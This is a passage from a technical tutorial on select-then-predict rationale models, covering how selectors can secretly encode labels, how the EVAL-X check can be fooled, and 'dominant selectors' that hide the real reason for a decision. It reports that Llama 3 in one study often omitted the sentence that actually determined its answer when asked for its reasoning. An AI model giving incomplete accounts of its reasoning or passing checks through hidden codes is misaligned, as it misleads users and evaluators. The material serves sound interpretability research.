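These pipelines work best when the rationales are whole sentences. On FEVER, the BERT pipeline's word overlap with human rationales was 0.812, compared with 0.234 for a REINFORCE model also trained on human rationales. On the film reviews, where people marked phrases, the pipeline reached only 0.145 and the REINFORCE model 0.285. The pipeline can only choose whole sentences, so it includes many words that the annotators left out.

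Joint training can also use human annotations, by adding a penalty whenever the selector disagrees with an annotator. In ERASER, the REINFORCE model had zero overlap with the human annotations on five datasets. Adding the penalty raised the overlap on three of them, but it stayed at zero on the other two, which have very long documents. Jain and colleagues gave both FRESH and the REINFORCE model annotations for 20%, 50% or all of the training texts. On the clinical-trial dataset, the annotations helped FRESH a little and the REINFORCE model considerably, though the REINFORCE model's results still varied between seeds. The annotations helped neither model on the reading-comprehension dataset.

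Annotations therefore help most with a method that otherwise trains badly. They also teach the selector to pick the passages that people consider relevant, which may not be the ones from which a network predicts best.

### One transformer in every role

A three-player version of the hard model adds a second predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is trained to make the first predictor more accurate and the second less accurate, so it can't leave important words out of the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß base their single-network design on this version, using one transformer as the selector and both predictors.

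The transformer first labels the complete text and scores its tokens. It then processes two altered versions of the text, one that mostly keeps the highlighted words and one that mostly keeps the rest. The first version should lead to the correct label. The second only needs to bring that label's probability below a set level, because requiring zero would be unnecessarily strict.

The method also has its own way of producing phrases. For each word $i$, the network outputs a strength $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the mask value of word $j$ is

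$$m_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the two words and the sigmoid squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training pulls the widths towards 3. At that width, a word passes 72% of its strength to its immediate neighbours, 26% to words two places away and 5% to words three places away. A high strength for "superb" would therefore pull up "is" and "acting" too. This encourages phrases without the penalty that drives other selectors to all or nothing.

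The design removes most of the training problems, because it needs no random draws, its gradients are exact, and the classifier never has to rely on a bad selection. But it meets none of the conditions for exclusion, because the label comes from the pass over the full text and the mask values are fractions. Its highlights therefore have the same status as soft scores, although Brinner and Zarrieß present the result as a rationalized classifier and it is competitive with hard models in their experiments.

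Someone who needs the guarantee could still use this network as the first stage of FRESH, by selecting snippets based on its scores and training a new predictor on those snippets alone. That would bring back the risk of losing accuracy, which the original design avoids.

### Rewarding the norm instead of the label

*Breaking Free from MMI* (MMI stands for maximum mutual information) keeps the hard structure but changes the selector's training signal. In the usual design, the selector and the predictor are both trained to reduce the prediction error. The paper argues that this signal can be too weak to make the selector find the whole rationale. Its example is a review that contains "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either half is enough to predict a positive label. Once the selector has found one half, adding the other barely reduces the error, so the gradient is small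 and the selector may leave the second half out.

To test this, the researchers took rationales that people had marked in beer and hotel reviews, replaced some of the words with random words from the same review, and gave the results to a trained predictor. On the reviews of a beer's smell, the predictor's error fell quickly until about 60% of the words were from the original rationale, then much more slowly.

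The norm of the predictor's encoding also kept growing. This is the length of the vector that the predictor's encoder makes from the selected words before the predictor outputs a label. The theory, from research on unfamiliar inputs, is that a trained network responds strongly to patterns it has learned and weakly to others. In the paper's toy example, a small matrix stands for the trained network. Its top row is all ones and its bottom row is all zeros. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) picks out the top row and produces (1, 1, 1), which has a norm of about 1.73. The input (0, 0, 0, 1) picks out the bottom row and produces a vector of zeros, which has a norm of 0.

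In the new method, N2R, the predictor still learns to predict the label from the selected words, but the selector learns to make the norm of their vector as large as possible. Training alternates between the two. The Gumbel-softmax produces a mask of zeros and ones, and the predictor receives only the selected words, so the guarantee is the same as for the standard model.

| Dataset | Standard | N2R | Both objectives |
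|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, smell | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The figures are word overlaps with human rationales, out of 100, when about 15% of the text is selected. The combination probably works best because the prediction error is a good signal early on, when the selector has found few of the right words, and the norm is a better one later.

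N2R's results also varied much less for the smell of beer, where the standard deviation over five seeds fell from 10.4 to 1.1. Those experiments used GRUs, an older and smaller kind of network. With BERT, the standard deviation on the same task was 4.5, and the researchers note that some competing methods became highly sensitive to their settings.

The theory is less secure than the results because the proof that the norm grows steadily assumes that useful information is spread evenly over the numbers in a vector, which the paper acknowledges may not hold. A large norm also only indicates that the network has learned to respond to the words. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, as in the case Liu and colleagues describe, the norm could reward the full stop too.

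### Extraction with a large language model

A large language model can produce a rationale without a specially trained selector. *Breaking Free from MMI* compares N2R with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which writes a label and then a quotation from the review in a single answer. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama's overlap with human rationales was 15.7 for the look of beer and 48.3 for hotel service, the latter about the same as N2R. Fine-tuning on the labels raised the beer score to 60.2.

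This isn't a hard rationale model, even if the quotations are good. Llama processes the whole review before it answers, and it writes the label first, so the label can't depend on the quotation. Asking for the quotation first wouldn't make it one, because the full review would still be in the prompt when Llama generated the label.

Splitting the task into two calls would restore the hard structure. The first call copies passages from the review, and a program checks that they are exact quotations. The second call starts a new conversation and receives only those passages and the list of possible labels. It must not receive the first call's comments or a provisional label, since either could contain information from the rest of the review. The argument for exclusion then applies to the second call just as it does to a small predictor.

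This arrangement avoids the gradient problem because nobody has to train the two parts together. But without joint training, the first call gets no feedback on whether its passages were enough for the second, unless someone fine-tunes it for that purpose. Like any selector, the first call may also pick a label before it chooses the passages.

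## Check whether the selection encodes the answer

A select-then-predict model can meet every condition for exclusion and still produce rationales that explain nothing. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe one that takes three steps to build:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Write a selector that runs this classifier first. If the label is positive, the selector keeps the first word of the text. If the label is negative, it keeps the first two.
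3. Train a predictor to output the classifier's label from the selected words alone.

For the film review in the running example, the selector keeps "the". If the classifier had called the review negative, the selector would have kept "the plot". The predictor only needs to count the words, because one means positive and two mean negative. It is as accurate as the full-text classifier, even though the only word it received for this review, "the", has no bearing on whether the review is positive.

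A selector encodes the answer when the predictor can get the label from the choice of tokens, or from meaningless tokens, instead of from what the text says. For example, it could keep a full stop for one label and a comma for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg call the results "Trojan explanations" and also describe a less obvious variety, in which one label has no code of its own. If the selector passes on clear evidence for every news topic except sport, the predictor can learn to output "sport" whenever it gets no evidence.

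### What counts as encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, made the idea precise. Let $v$ be the selected positions, $a$ the words at those positions, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the selector chose exactly those positions. The selection encodes the label $y$ if

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

The right side is the probability of the label given the words alone. The left side is its probability given the words and the fact that the selector picked them. Suppose half of all reviews that begin with "the" are positive, so the right side is 0.5. In Zheng and colleagues' model, a selection of "the" alone almost always goes with a positive review, so the left side might be 0.9. The difference comes from information that the predictor has and a reader of the highlight doesn't. If the two sides are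 equal, the reader can learn as much about the label from the words as the predictor can.

The definition also covers selections that look sensible. For example, in the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector could infer a negative label from "not great" but select "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review. The label is right and the rationale looks convincing, even though "terrible" describes the day.

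### Why joint training can favour a code

Encoding can be the best solution to the training problem, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved. Their lemma concerns a selector and predictor that learn together, with a penalty that grows with every selected token. It assumes that the text fully determines the label and that there are no more labels than tokens. Under these conditions, the best possible model selects at most one token per text. The proof is short:

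1. The text determines the label, so a flexible enough selector can work out the label by itself.
2. Give each label its own position in the text. There are enough positions, because there are no more labels than tokens.
3. The selector keeps only the token at the position that stands for the label. The predictor looks up the label from the position and is always right, whatever the token is.
4. A model that selects more tokens can't be more accurate than this, and it pays a larger penalty.

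With two labels, the selector could encode its answer for the nine-word film review by keeping "the" for positive and "plot" for negative. Selecting "acting is superb" instead would incur three times the length penalty without improving the prediction. The penalty, which Lei and colleagues added to make rationales readable, therefore favors the code over the readable phrase.

Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to uncertain labels, where the selector has to send a probability. A beer review of 145 words has 10,586 different masks with at most two selected words, enough to send the probability of "positive" to four decimal places. Replacing the penalty with a target length doesn't solve the problem, since a longer selection allows more masks.

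The lemma describes the best solution, which real training may not reach. To reach it, the selector would have to become a good classifier, and the predictor would have to learn the selector's code. In Lei and colleagues' beer experiments, about 95% of the words selected for a beer's look came from sentences about its look, which a pure position code would not produce. But the lemma shows that the objective does not prevent a code, so someone has to check each trained model for one.

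### Recognizing a digit from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues found that, in a model that recognizes handwritten digits, the choice of pixel conveyed nearly all the information about the answer. The model was trained with L2X, a 2018 method that trains the selector and predictor together. The selector passed only one of each image's 784 pixels to the predictor, which still identified 96.0% of the digits. A classifier that received the whole image identified 97.8%. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the predictor must have used the pixel's location.

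To detect this, they trained a separate model, EVAL-X, to predict the label from parts of the input. In every training example, they hid each feature (a pixel or word) with probability one half. Because this hiding is unrelated to the label, EVAL-X can't learn a code from it and can only learn what the visible features reveal. They then ran EVAL-X on the selections of the model being checked and compared its accuracy with that model's own. ROAR wouldn't work here, because it trains its new model on the selections themselves, and that model can learn the code too.

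They also built REAL-X, a hard model based on the same principle. Its predictor learns from random selections, and its selector learns to choose features that help this predictor. The predictor never adapts to the selector, so the two can't learn a shared arbitrary code.

| Method | Own accuracy | Accuracy according to EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
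| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. INVASE, from 2019, is another joint method. BASE-X is the most useful comparison because it uses the same gradients and length penalty as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together. The gap between 56.9% and 86.7% therefore comes mainly from joint training. REAL-X also scores seven points lower when evaluated with EVAL-X, perhaps because its selector has adapted to quirks of its own predictor.

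The same pattern appeared in 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X and BASE-X had accuracies of 75.0% and 74.3%, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% and 51.7% from their selections, barely better than chance. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57).

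The radiologists clearly preferred REAL-X, which agrees with the EVAL-X results, but they were judging plausibility, so an expert's approval can't replace a test for encoding. The radiologists ranked the three joint methods in the reverse of EVAL-X's order, although the EVAL-X accuracies were too close together for that order to mean much.

### Guessing the output from the mask

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for encoding in text models with a simpler test. They threw away the words, kept only the zeros and ones of each mask, and trained a small network to guess the model's output from them. If the mask contains no information about the output, the network should do no better than chance. These are its accuracies, in percent:

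| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (20 discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

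A dash means that training did not converge. Almost every result is above chance, and on IMDB the mask alone predicted the REINFORCE model's output in 69.1% of cases.

A second test ignored the meaning of the selected words. It guessed the output from the number of selected tokens and the counts of capital letters, commas, full stops, dashes and a few other symbols. Punctuation can differ between topics anyway, so the results should be compared with the same test on the full text. On AG News, the counts from the full articles gave 41.4%, while the counts from the selected text gave 46.8% for Lei and colleagues' model, 47.7% for Bastings and colleagues' and 43.3% for FRESH. The selected text gave the higher score in all nine comparisons across four datasets, though in some by only about one point.

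Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this does not prove that the predictor uses the signal, only that nothing guarantees it doesn't. The signal can also exist without the selector encoding the answer. If positive reviews tend to end with a verdict and negative ones to open with a complaint, a selector that picks only relevant text will still choose different positions for the two labels. Guessing is also easier if the model outputs one label more often than the others, so always guessing the model's most common output is a fairer baseline than chance.

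FRESH's results need particular care because its predictor gets a snippet cut out of the text. If the program closes up the gaps, the predictor doesn't know where the snippet came from, so a network that reads the full mask has information the predictor lacks. But the snippet can still encode the answer. Zheng and colleagues' code would work even here, because "the" and "the plot" differ in length.

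Someone with access to the predictor can test for a position code more directly by keeping the mask, replacing the selected words with words from the same positions in other texts, and running the predictor again. If the label usually stays the same, the predictor is using the mask to choose it.

### Learning from random fragments

A predictor can also learn from fragments selected without regard to the label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, but a model trained on full reviews got only about 58% right when given the same fragments. The fragments therefore contained little information about the beer's smell, which the label described.

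The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so most of it was memorization. This failure differs from L2X's, whose one-pixel code also worked on new images. It still matters for joint training, because the selector learns from the predictor's results on the training texts. If the predictor does well on those texts with any fragment, the selector gets no training signal to pick better ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that the selector can then create a correlation that the dataset doesn't have. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector happens to keep just the full stop in 30 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. Of those 40 snippets, 75% come from positive reviews, so the predictor starts to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. This rewards the selector for choosing full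 stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation.

Their remedy adds a third network, the attacker. It selects snippets that make the current predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker learns to select snippets that the predictor labels wrongly.
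2. The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to output 50% for each label when it gets the attacker's snippets.

A mixed review could cause trouble because the attacker might select real criticism, such as "plot is thin" from the film review, and the predictor would learn to treat it as noise. Liu and colleagues reply that real evidence is more common in texts with the matching label. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the selector picks "superb" from 80 positive reviews and the attacker picks it from 20 negative ones. The predictor's target is 1 in the first 80 cases and 0.5 in the other 20, so its best output is 0.90. If the selector and attacker each pick the full stop 100 times, the best output is 0.75. The predictor is therefore more confident when given "superb" than when given the full stop, so training favours selecting "superb".

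With about 10% of the text selected, adding the attacker raised the word overlap with human rationales for a beer's look from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100, and classification accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. Overlap improved by between 0.9 and 9.0 points in all nine combinations of three aspects and three selection lengths. These experiments used a single random seed. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, the standard model's overlap varied far more between seeds for smell than for look, so the 9.0-point gain for look is more convincing than the 2.9-point gain for smell.

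The attack tests for encoding more directly than overlap with human rationales does. The attacker succeeded in most cases against the standard model, but only around 50% of the time against the model trained to resist it, which is the rate random labels would give.

### Earlier remedies

**A complement predictor.** The three-player design, in which a second predictor tries to find the label from the unselected words, was originally a defence against encoding. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reasons that if the selector passes on only a code, the useful words must still be in the rest of the text. The paper tests this on short passages about a beer's look, with about eight selected words:

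| Model | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Standard with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector also receives a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The third row shows the risk of giving the selector a provisional label. Accuracy from the words this selector kept almost equals the 87.1% of a full-text model, but so does accuracy from the words it left out. For a beer that "looks pretty gross", it kept ". looks", "no" and "no". The full system, which includes the complement predictor, kept "pretty gross".

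Zheng and colleagues point out that this defence can fail, because the selector can pass on all the useful words along with its code. The complement predictor then has nothing useful to work with, while the main predictor may use only the code. Including the useful words even makes the rationale look better.

**A shared encoder.** In FR, the predictor and selector share an encoder, which also has to process full reviews. This makes it harder for the predictor to specialize in meaningless fragments. To test this, Liu and colleagues taught the selector, before joint training, to encode the label by keeping the first token of a review for one label and dropping it for the other. With the strongest version of this code, the standard model still classified 87.6% of reviews correctly, but its overlap with human rationales was only 8.8 out of 100. FR's accuracy was 84.8% and its overlap was 51.0.

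Without the planted code, the standard model has an accuracy of 90.0% and an overlap of 65.5 on this task, so the code ruined its rationales but lowered its accuracy by only 2.4 points. Sharing an encoder, as FR does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The code also lowered FR's overlap, which was 67.0 without it. FR's proof of resistance assumes a perfectly trained model, and adding the attacker to FR later raised its overlap further, for example from 50.8 to 57.7 for a beer's look.

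### How EVAL-X can be fooled

EVAL-X is good at detecting arbitrary codes, but a selector can evade it by choosing words that are typical of the label. Hsia and colleagues showed this on long film reviews. They counted how often each token occurs in positive and in negative training reviews. For each new review, they ran a full-text classifier and selected the tokens most typical of the label it predicted, using no other information about the classifier. They counted an explanation as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10 points below the classifier's 92.5%.

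| Selected tokens | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

EVAL-X detected the trick with one or five selected tokens, but not with ten or more. Someone who has the evaluator's weights can make the trick work even better by searching each review for a single token that makes the evaluator output the desired label.

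Whether this is a failure of EVAL-X depends on the test's purpose. EVAL-X correctly detects that words such as "superb" reveal the label through their meaning, but it can't show that the selector looked for evidence before it chose a label. A selector that chooses a label first and then picks words to fit it is a dominant selector, and finding one requires testing the selector itself.

EVAL-X has another weakness with long texts. If the program hides each word with a probability of one half, a 200-word review keeps about 100 words and practically never as few as 20, so the evaluator would not be trained on rationales that contain 10% of the text. Low accuracy on such a rationale could mean that the selection encodes the answer or only that the rationale is unusually short. The masking that Hase and colleagues used, which keeps between 5% and 50% of the tokens, would suit text better.

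A more basic problem arises when some words determine which other words matter. Puli and colleagues proved that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score can't encode the answer. But when a length limit keeps every selection below that score, one that encodes the answer can score higher than one that doesn't. REAL-X has the same problem. When Puli and colleagues let it select only one of four image patches, it selected the patch that showed the relevant animal and always left out the color that determined which patch was relevant.

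They found the same behaviour in Llama 3, using artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." This was followed by either a confirmation or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had used to decide. Llama selected "hollow" after the confirmation and "resplendent" after the instruction to swap. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the right adjective but left out the second sentence, which was needed to know which adjective described the film.

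A hard model built from two separate language model calls could fail in this way even though exclusion holds. The second call would receive "hollow" and correctly answer "negative", but the user would never learn which sentence determined the answer.

Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty measures how much the label helps predict whether the selector would choose those positions, given the words there. With a large enough penalty, every encoding selection scores below every non-encoding one. The Llama explanations scored −2.78, far below −0.69, the score for guessing between two labels.

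The theory is stronger than EVAL-X's, but the penalty is hard to estimate. The Llama experiment used only the five most common selections. In ordinary film reviews, almost every mask is unique, so there would be little data for each one.

### Labels that leak through soft scores

Soft scores can also encode the answer, because most methods calculate them for one particular label. In the film review, the top word is "superb" when the scores are for "positive", but it might be "thin" when they are for "negative". *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that if a program scores each text for its true label, the top-scoring features can predict the labels better than the complete input does. Even when the scores are for the predicted label, the selection hides evidence for other labels and makes the predicted one look more certain than it is.

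FRESH uses token scores from a first model to select the snippets for a new predictor. The program should score each training text for the label that the first model predicts. If it used the true label, the predictor would train on snippets that give away the answer, and nobody could produce such snippets for a new text, because its true label is unknown.

The shape of a mask can also leak the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. Masking the object leaves a hole on the same side, so a retrained model can still give the right answer. An explanation that correctly picked out the object then gets a bad score.

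### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the model's masks and outputs, and to train extra networks later:

1. **Read the selections, sorted by predicted label.** A hundred snippets per label are enough to reveal full stops, first words or a consistent difference in length. This takes minutes and catches the crudest codes.
2. **Compare accuracy on training and new texts.** A large gap suggests that the predictor has memorized fragments. A small gap proves little, because Zheng and colleagues' code works equally well on new texts.
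3. **Guess the output from the mask, then from punctuation counts.** Use the most common output as the baseline for the mask and the full text as the baseline for punctuation. If either test beats its baseline, swap the selected words to find out whether the predictor relies on the signal.
4. **Train EVAL-X on random selections of realistic length.** If its accuracy on the rationales is far below the model's own, try it on human-marked snippets of the same length. If it does well on those, the rationales probably contain a code.
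5. **Train an attacker against the finished predictor.** With two labels, a success rate well above 50% is a reason to read the attacker's snippets. Real criticism from positive reviews is harmless, but full stops and stray articles are not.

If a model fails, the developer can retrain it with random selections, an attacker or a shared encoder, and then repeat the last three checks. The repeated checks should use a new evaluator and attacker that played no part in the training, since a selector can learn to pass a check that uses a network it trained against.

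## Check why the selector chose those words

A hard rationale model can pass every test for encoding and still fail to show the reason for its label. The selector reads the whole text, so it can choose a label based on one word and then select a different word that supports the same label.

### The dominant selector

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. They illustrate it with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In their example, "Iran" appears mostly in negative training reviews, while "disappointed" is a weaker sign because many positive reviews contain "not disappointed". The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". If "Hawaii" replaced "Iran", the output would be "positive".

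The predictor learns to rely on the weaker word because the selector passes it on mostly when the review is negative. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. The selector passes the word on only when it has already classified the review as negative, which it does for 50 reviews, 47 of them correctly. The predictor therefore learns that a review is negative 94% of the time when it receives "disappointed", although only 60% of the reviews containing the word are negative. By Puli and colleagues' definition, this gap is a form of encoding, but nobody would notice it by reading the snippets. With a stronger word, such as "awful", there would be almost no gap for EVAL-X to detect.

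The selector in this example has learned to imitate human annotators, who would avoid giving a country as their reason. Training on human annotations can therefore teach a selector to leave out the words that a user most needs to see.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a simpler model with the same fault. If a text contains "very good", the model selects "very" and outputs 1. If it contains "not good", the model selects "not" and outputs −0.8. "Good" is essential in both cases, but the model doesn't select it.

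A dominant selector makes it very hard to dispute a decision. The reviewer could object that wanting a longer film isn't a criticism of it. The developer would probably agree, conclude that the model gave too much weight to "disappointed", and add more training examples with that word. The model would still mark down films about Iran. If the reviewer suspected that the country mattered, the highlight would count as evidence against them, because the predictor never received "Iran", even though the country affected the model's decision through the selector.

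This matters less if the purpose is to explain the data. Liu and colleagues think rationales explain the connection between a text and its label, not a specific model's output. But someone who disputes a decision is asking about the model that made it.

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, deliberately produced this kind of concealment. They trained a model on census data to accept only men, and let the selector pass on only one of 12 facts about each person. At first it passed on the person's sex. When they penalized that choice, it passed on education for men and weekly working hours for women, so the predictor could still distinguish men from women. The choice of fact is also a code for the person's sex, but each explanation looks reasonable on its own. A rejected woman would learn only that the decision was based on her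 working hours.

### Replacing words with synonyms

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale explains little unless people understand how the selector chose it. To study this, they trained two hard models, Bastings and colleagues' HardKuma model and Lei and colleagues' REINFORCE model, on film-review sentences with five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

A program then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time, for example "story" with "narrative". Each new word had to be one that BERT predicted would fit naturally and that a dictionary listed as a synonym. Five graduate students checked 100 replacements and found that 91 kept the sentiment. They judged the original rationale still adequate in all 91. The analysis covered only replacements that left the model's label unchanged.

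| | HardKuma | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Share of words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Replacements that changed two or more selections | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of changes that fell on the replaced word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

The REINFORCE result is fairly mild, because most changes were the replaced word itself entering or leaving the rationale. The HardKuma result is more worrying, because over 70% of its changes involved other words, often five or more words away. Zheng and colleagues found no clear relationship between those words and the replaced one. The changes also occurred across most sentences.

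Selections of sentiment words changed less often than selections of other words. In the REINFORCE model, adjectives made up 30.6% of the selected words but only 20.6% of the changes, while nouns made up 33.6% of the selected words and 42.7% of the changes.

These numbers come from two very small models, each with about 7.3 million parameters, compared with about 110 million in standard BERT. Each took around 15 minutes to train on a laptop. Zheng and colleagues trained only one HardKuma model, so the difference between the two methods could partly be chance. Larger selectors might be steadier, but this study doesn't show whether they are.

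Instability is also different from dominance. A review may contain several good snippets, and a selector that scores them almost equally can switch between them after a tiny change. A dominant selector could be perfectly stable. The study also kept only replacements that preserved the label, which left out cases like "Iran" and "Hawaii", where the label flips.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to predict the selector. The participants, graduate students who knew machine learning, first saw ten examples of the model's selections before and after a replacement. In each of the 20 questions that followed, they saw two such pairs and had to pick the real one. They were right in 45 of 80 answers, or 56%.

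Someone guessing would get at least 45 right about one time in six, so the result is no evidence that the participants understood the selector. It is also only weak evidence that they didn't, because with 80 answers the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 67%, and the participants had only ten examples to learn from.

In the study, people had to predict the selection, but users usually care more about the label. The test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* would be more relevant. If hard rationales are useful, people who see them should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar texts.

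### Finding the hidden word

A more direct check is to replace unselected words and run both the selector and the predictor again. A flipped label is not enough to show that the selector is at fault. If "thin" becomes "brilliant" in the running example and the new rationale is "plot is brilliant", the selector has passed on the word that made the difference. The suspicious case is a flip in which the changed word appears in neither rationale:

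| Country in the review | Rationale (fictional) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | disappointed | negative |
| Hawaii | interesting | positive |

The predictor received neither country, so the selector must have reacted to the change. For a review of 145 words, trying three replacements per word takes at most 435 runs. A flip like this shows that a word hidden from the predictor mattered, but finding no flips doesn't prove that the hidden words didn't matter, because nobody can try every replacement and combination.

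Soft scores can help the tester choose which words to replace. The selector outputs a probability for each word, so gradient × input can estimate how much "Iran" contributed to the selection of "disappointed". If "Iran" scores highly, the tester can replace it and check whether the selector still selects "disappointed".

However, using soft scores as the final explanation leaves the problem unsolved, because a low score doesn't guarantee that a word was irrelevant to the selector either. There are also far more scores to interpret. A 145-word review involves 145 choices, and explaining each with one score per word gives 21,025 scores. Explaining the probability of the whole mask instead needs only 145 scores, but mixes the reasons for all the choices.

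Another option is to delete the rationale and run the whole system again, though the results are hard to interpret. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) did this with a model based on Lei and colleagues' design. The label's probability fell by 19.12 percentage points, compared with 52.90 for their own model, which classifies a sentence by its similarity to typical training sentences. They conclude that only their method shows all the words behind a prediction. But a selector that runs again may find other good evidence in the remaining text, and their method chooses its highlights by deleting words, much as the test does.

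### Predict first, then select

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, called predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor labels the full text, $\hat{y} = m_p(x)$.
2. The selector chooses words to support that label.
3. The predictor reads those words alone and must give the same label, $m_p(h \odot x) = \hat{y}$.

In the running example, the predictor would read all nine words and output "positive". The selector might then select "acting is superb", which passes if the predictor still outputs "positive" when given only those three words.

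This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, meaning that they are enough for the same predictor to reach it. The selector can't determine the label, because the label already exists when the selector starts, and accuracy doesn't fall. However, the design doesn't show that the other words played no part. "Thin" and "but" may also have affected the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg are right that this makes a dominant selector impossible, but the predictor can still rely on a hidden reason. Suppose the predictor classifies the other review as negative because of "Iran", and the selector picks "disappointed". If the predictor also outputs "negative" for that word alone, the highlight passes and the user sees exactly what the dominant selector would have shown. The claim that accompanies the highlight is more modest and more accurate, but a user who overlooks the difference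 is no better informed.

Nonsense can also pass the verification step. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla, and its answer didn't change when the question was cut to "did", while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions on that dataset averaged 2.27 words, and people's scores fell from 80.58 to 31.72 out of 100 when they were given these instead of the full questions. After the model was trained further to be uncertain about such fragments, the shortened questions averaged 4.97 words, and the model was just as accurate on normal questions.

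### Asking why not the other label

A highlight can pass verification without being informative, so Jacovi and Goldberg add a comparison with another label. The user names the label they expected and highlights the words they think support it. If the predictor doesn't give that label from those words, it doesn't use them as evidence for that label. If it does, the program searches for the smallest set of additional words that changes the prediction back to the original label.

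In one example, a model labeled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model correctly output "business". Adding just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the label back to science and technology.

This comparison could show the user that "Iran" made the difference, which plain predict-select-verify would not reveal. An automatic version starts from the longest selection that gives the other label, which here might be the whole review except for "Iran". Adding that word would then flip the output to "negative". But the program finds the words by brute force, which is feasible for a sentence but not for a long review.

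### The dispute over the order

Zheng and colleagues want the rationale to come before the prediction. In their view, the selector should collect evidence without bias, and the predictor should evaluate it to choose a label. They also object that the comparison with another label runs the predictor on masked sentences, which are unlike its training data and could lead to arbitrary outputs.

The second objection is strong against an ordinary classifier but weaker against Jacovi and Goldberg's own version. They used BERT, which is pretrained on partly masked text, and included randomly highlighted texts when they trained it to classify. It is uncertain how much this helps, because random highlights may not resemble those a selector or a user would choose.

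Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, deal with this more directly. Their network labels the full text and scores each token in the same pass. In a second pass during training, it keeps the tokens that score above a threshold and changes the rest. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

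where the first term is the ordinary prediction error, the second penalizes a different label in the second pass, and the third penalizes long selections. The network therefore practises on the same kind of incomplete text that the verification step uses.

They consider three ways to change the other tokens: replace them with a fixed blank, draw random replacements, or search for the most damaging ones. The third is the strictest test. If the selected words preserved the label whatever the other words were, predict-select-verify would regain much of what it gives up. "Disappointed" would fail this test because putting "Hawaii" among the other words would change the label.

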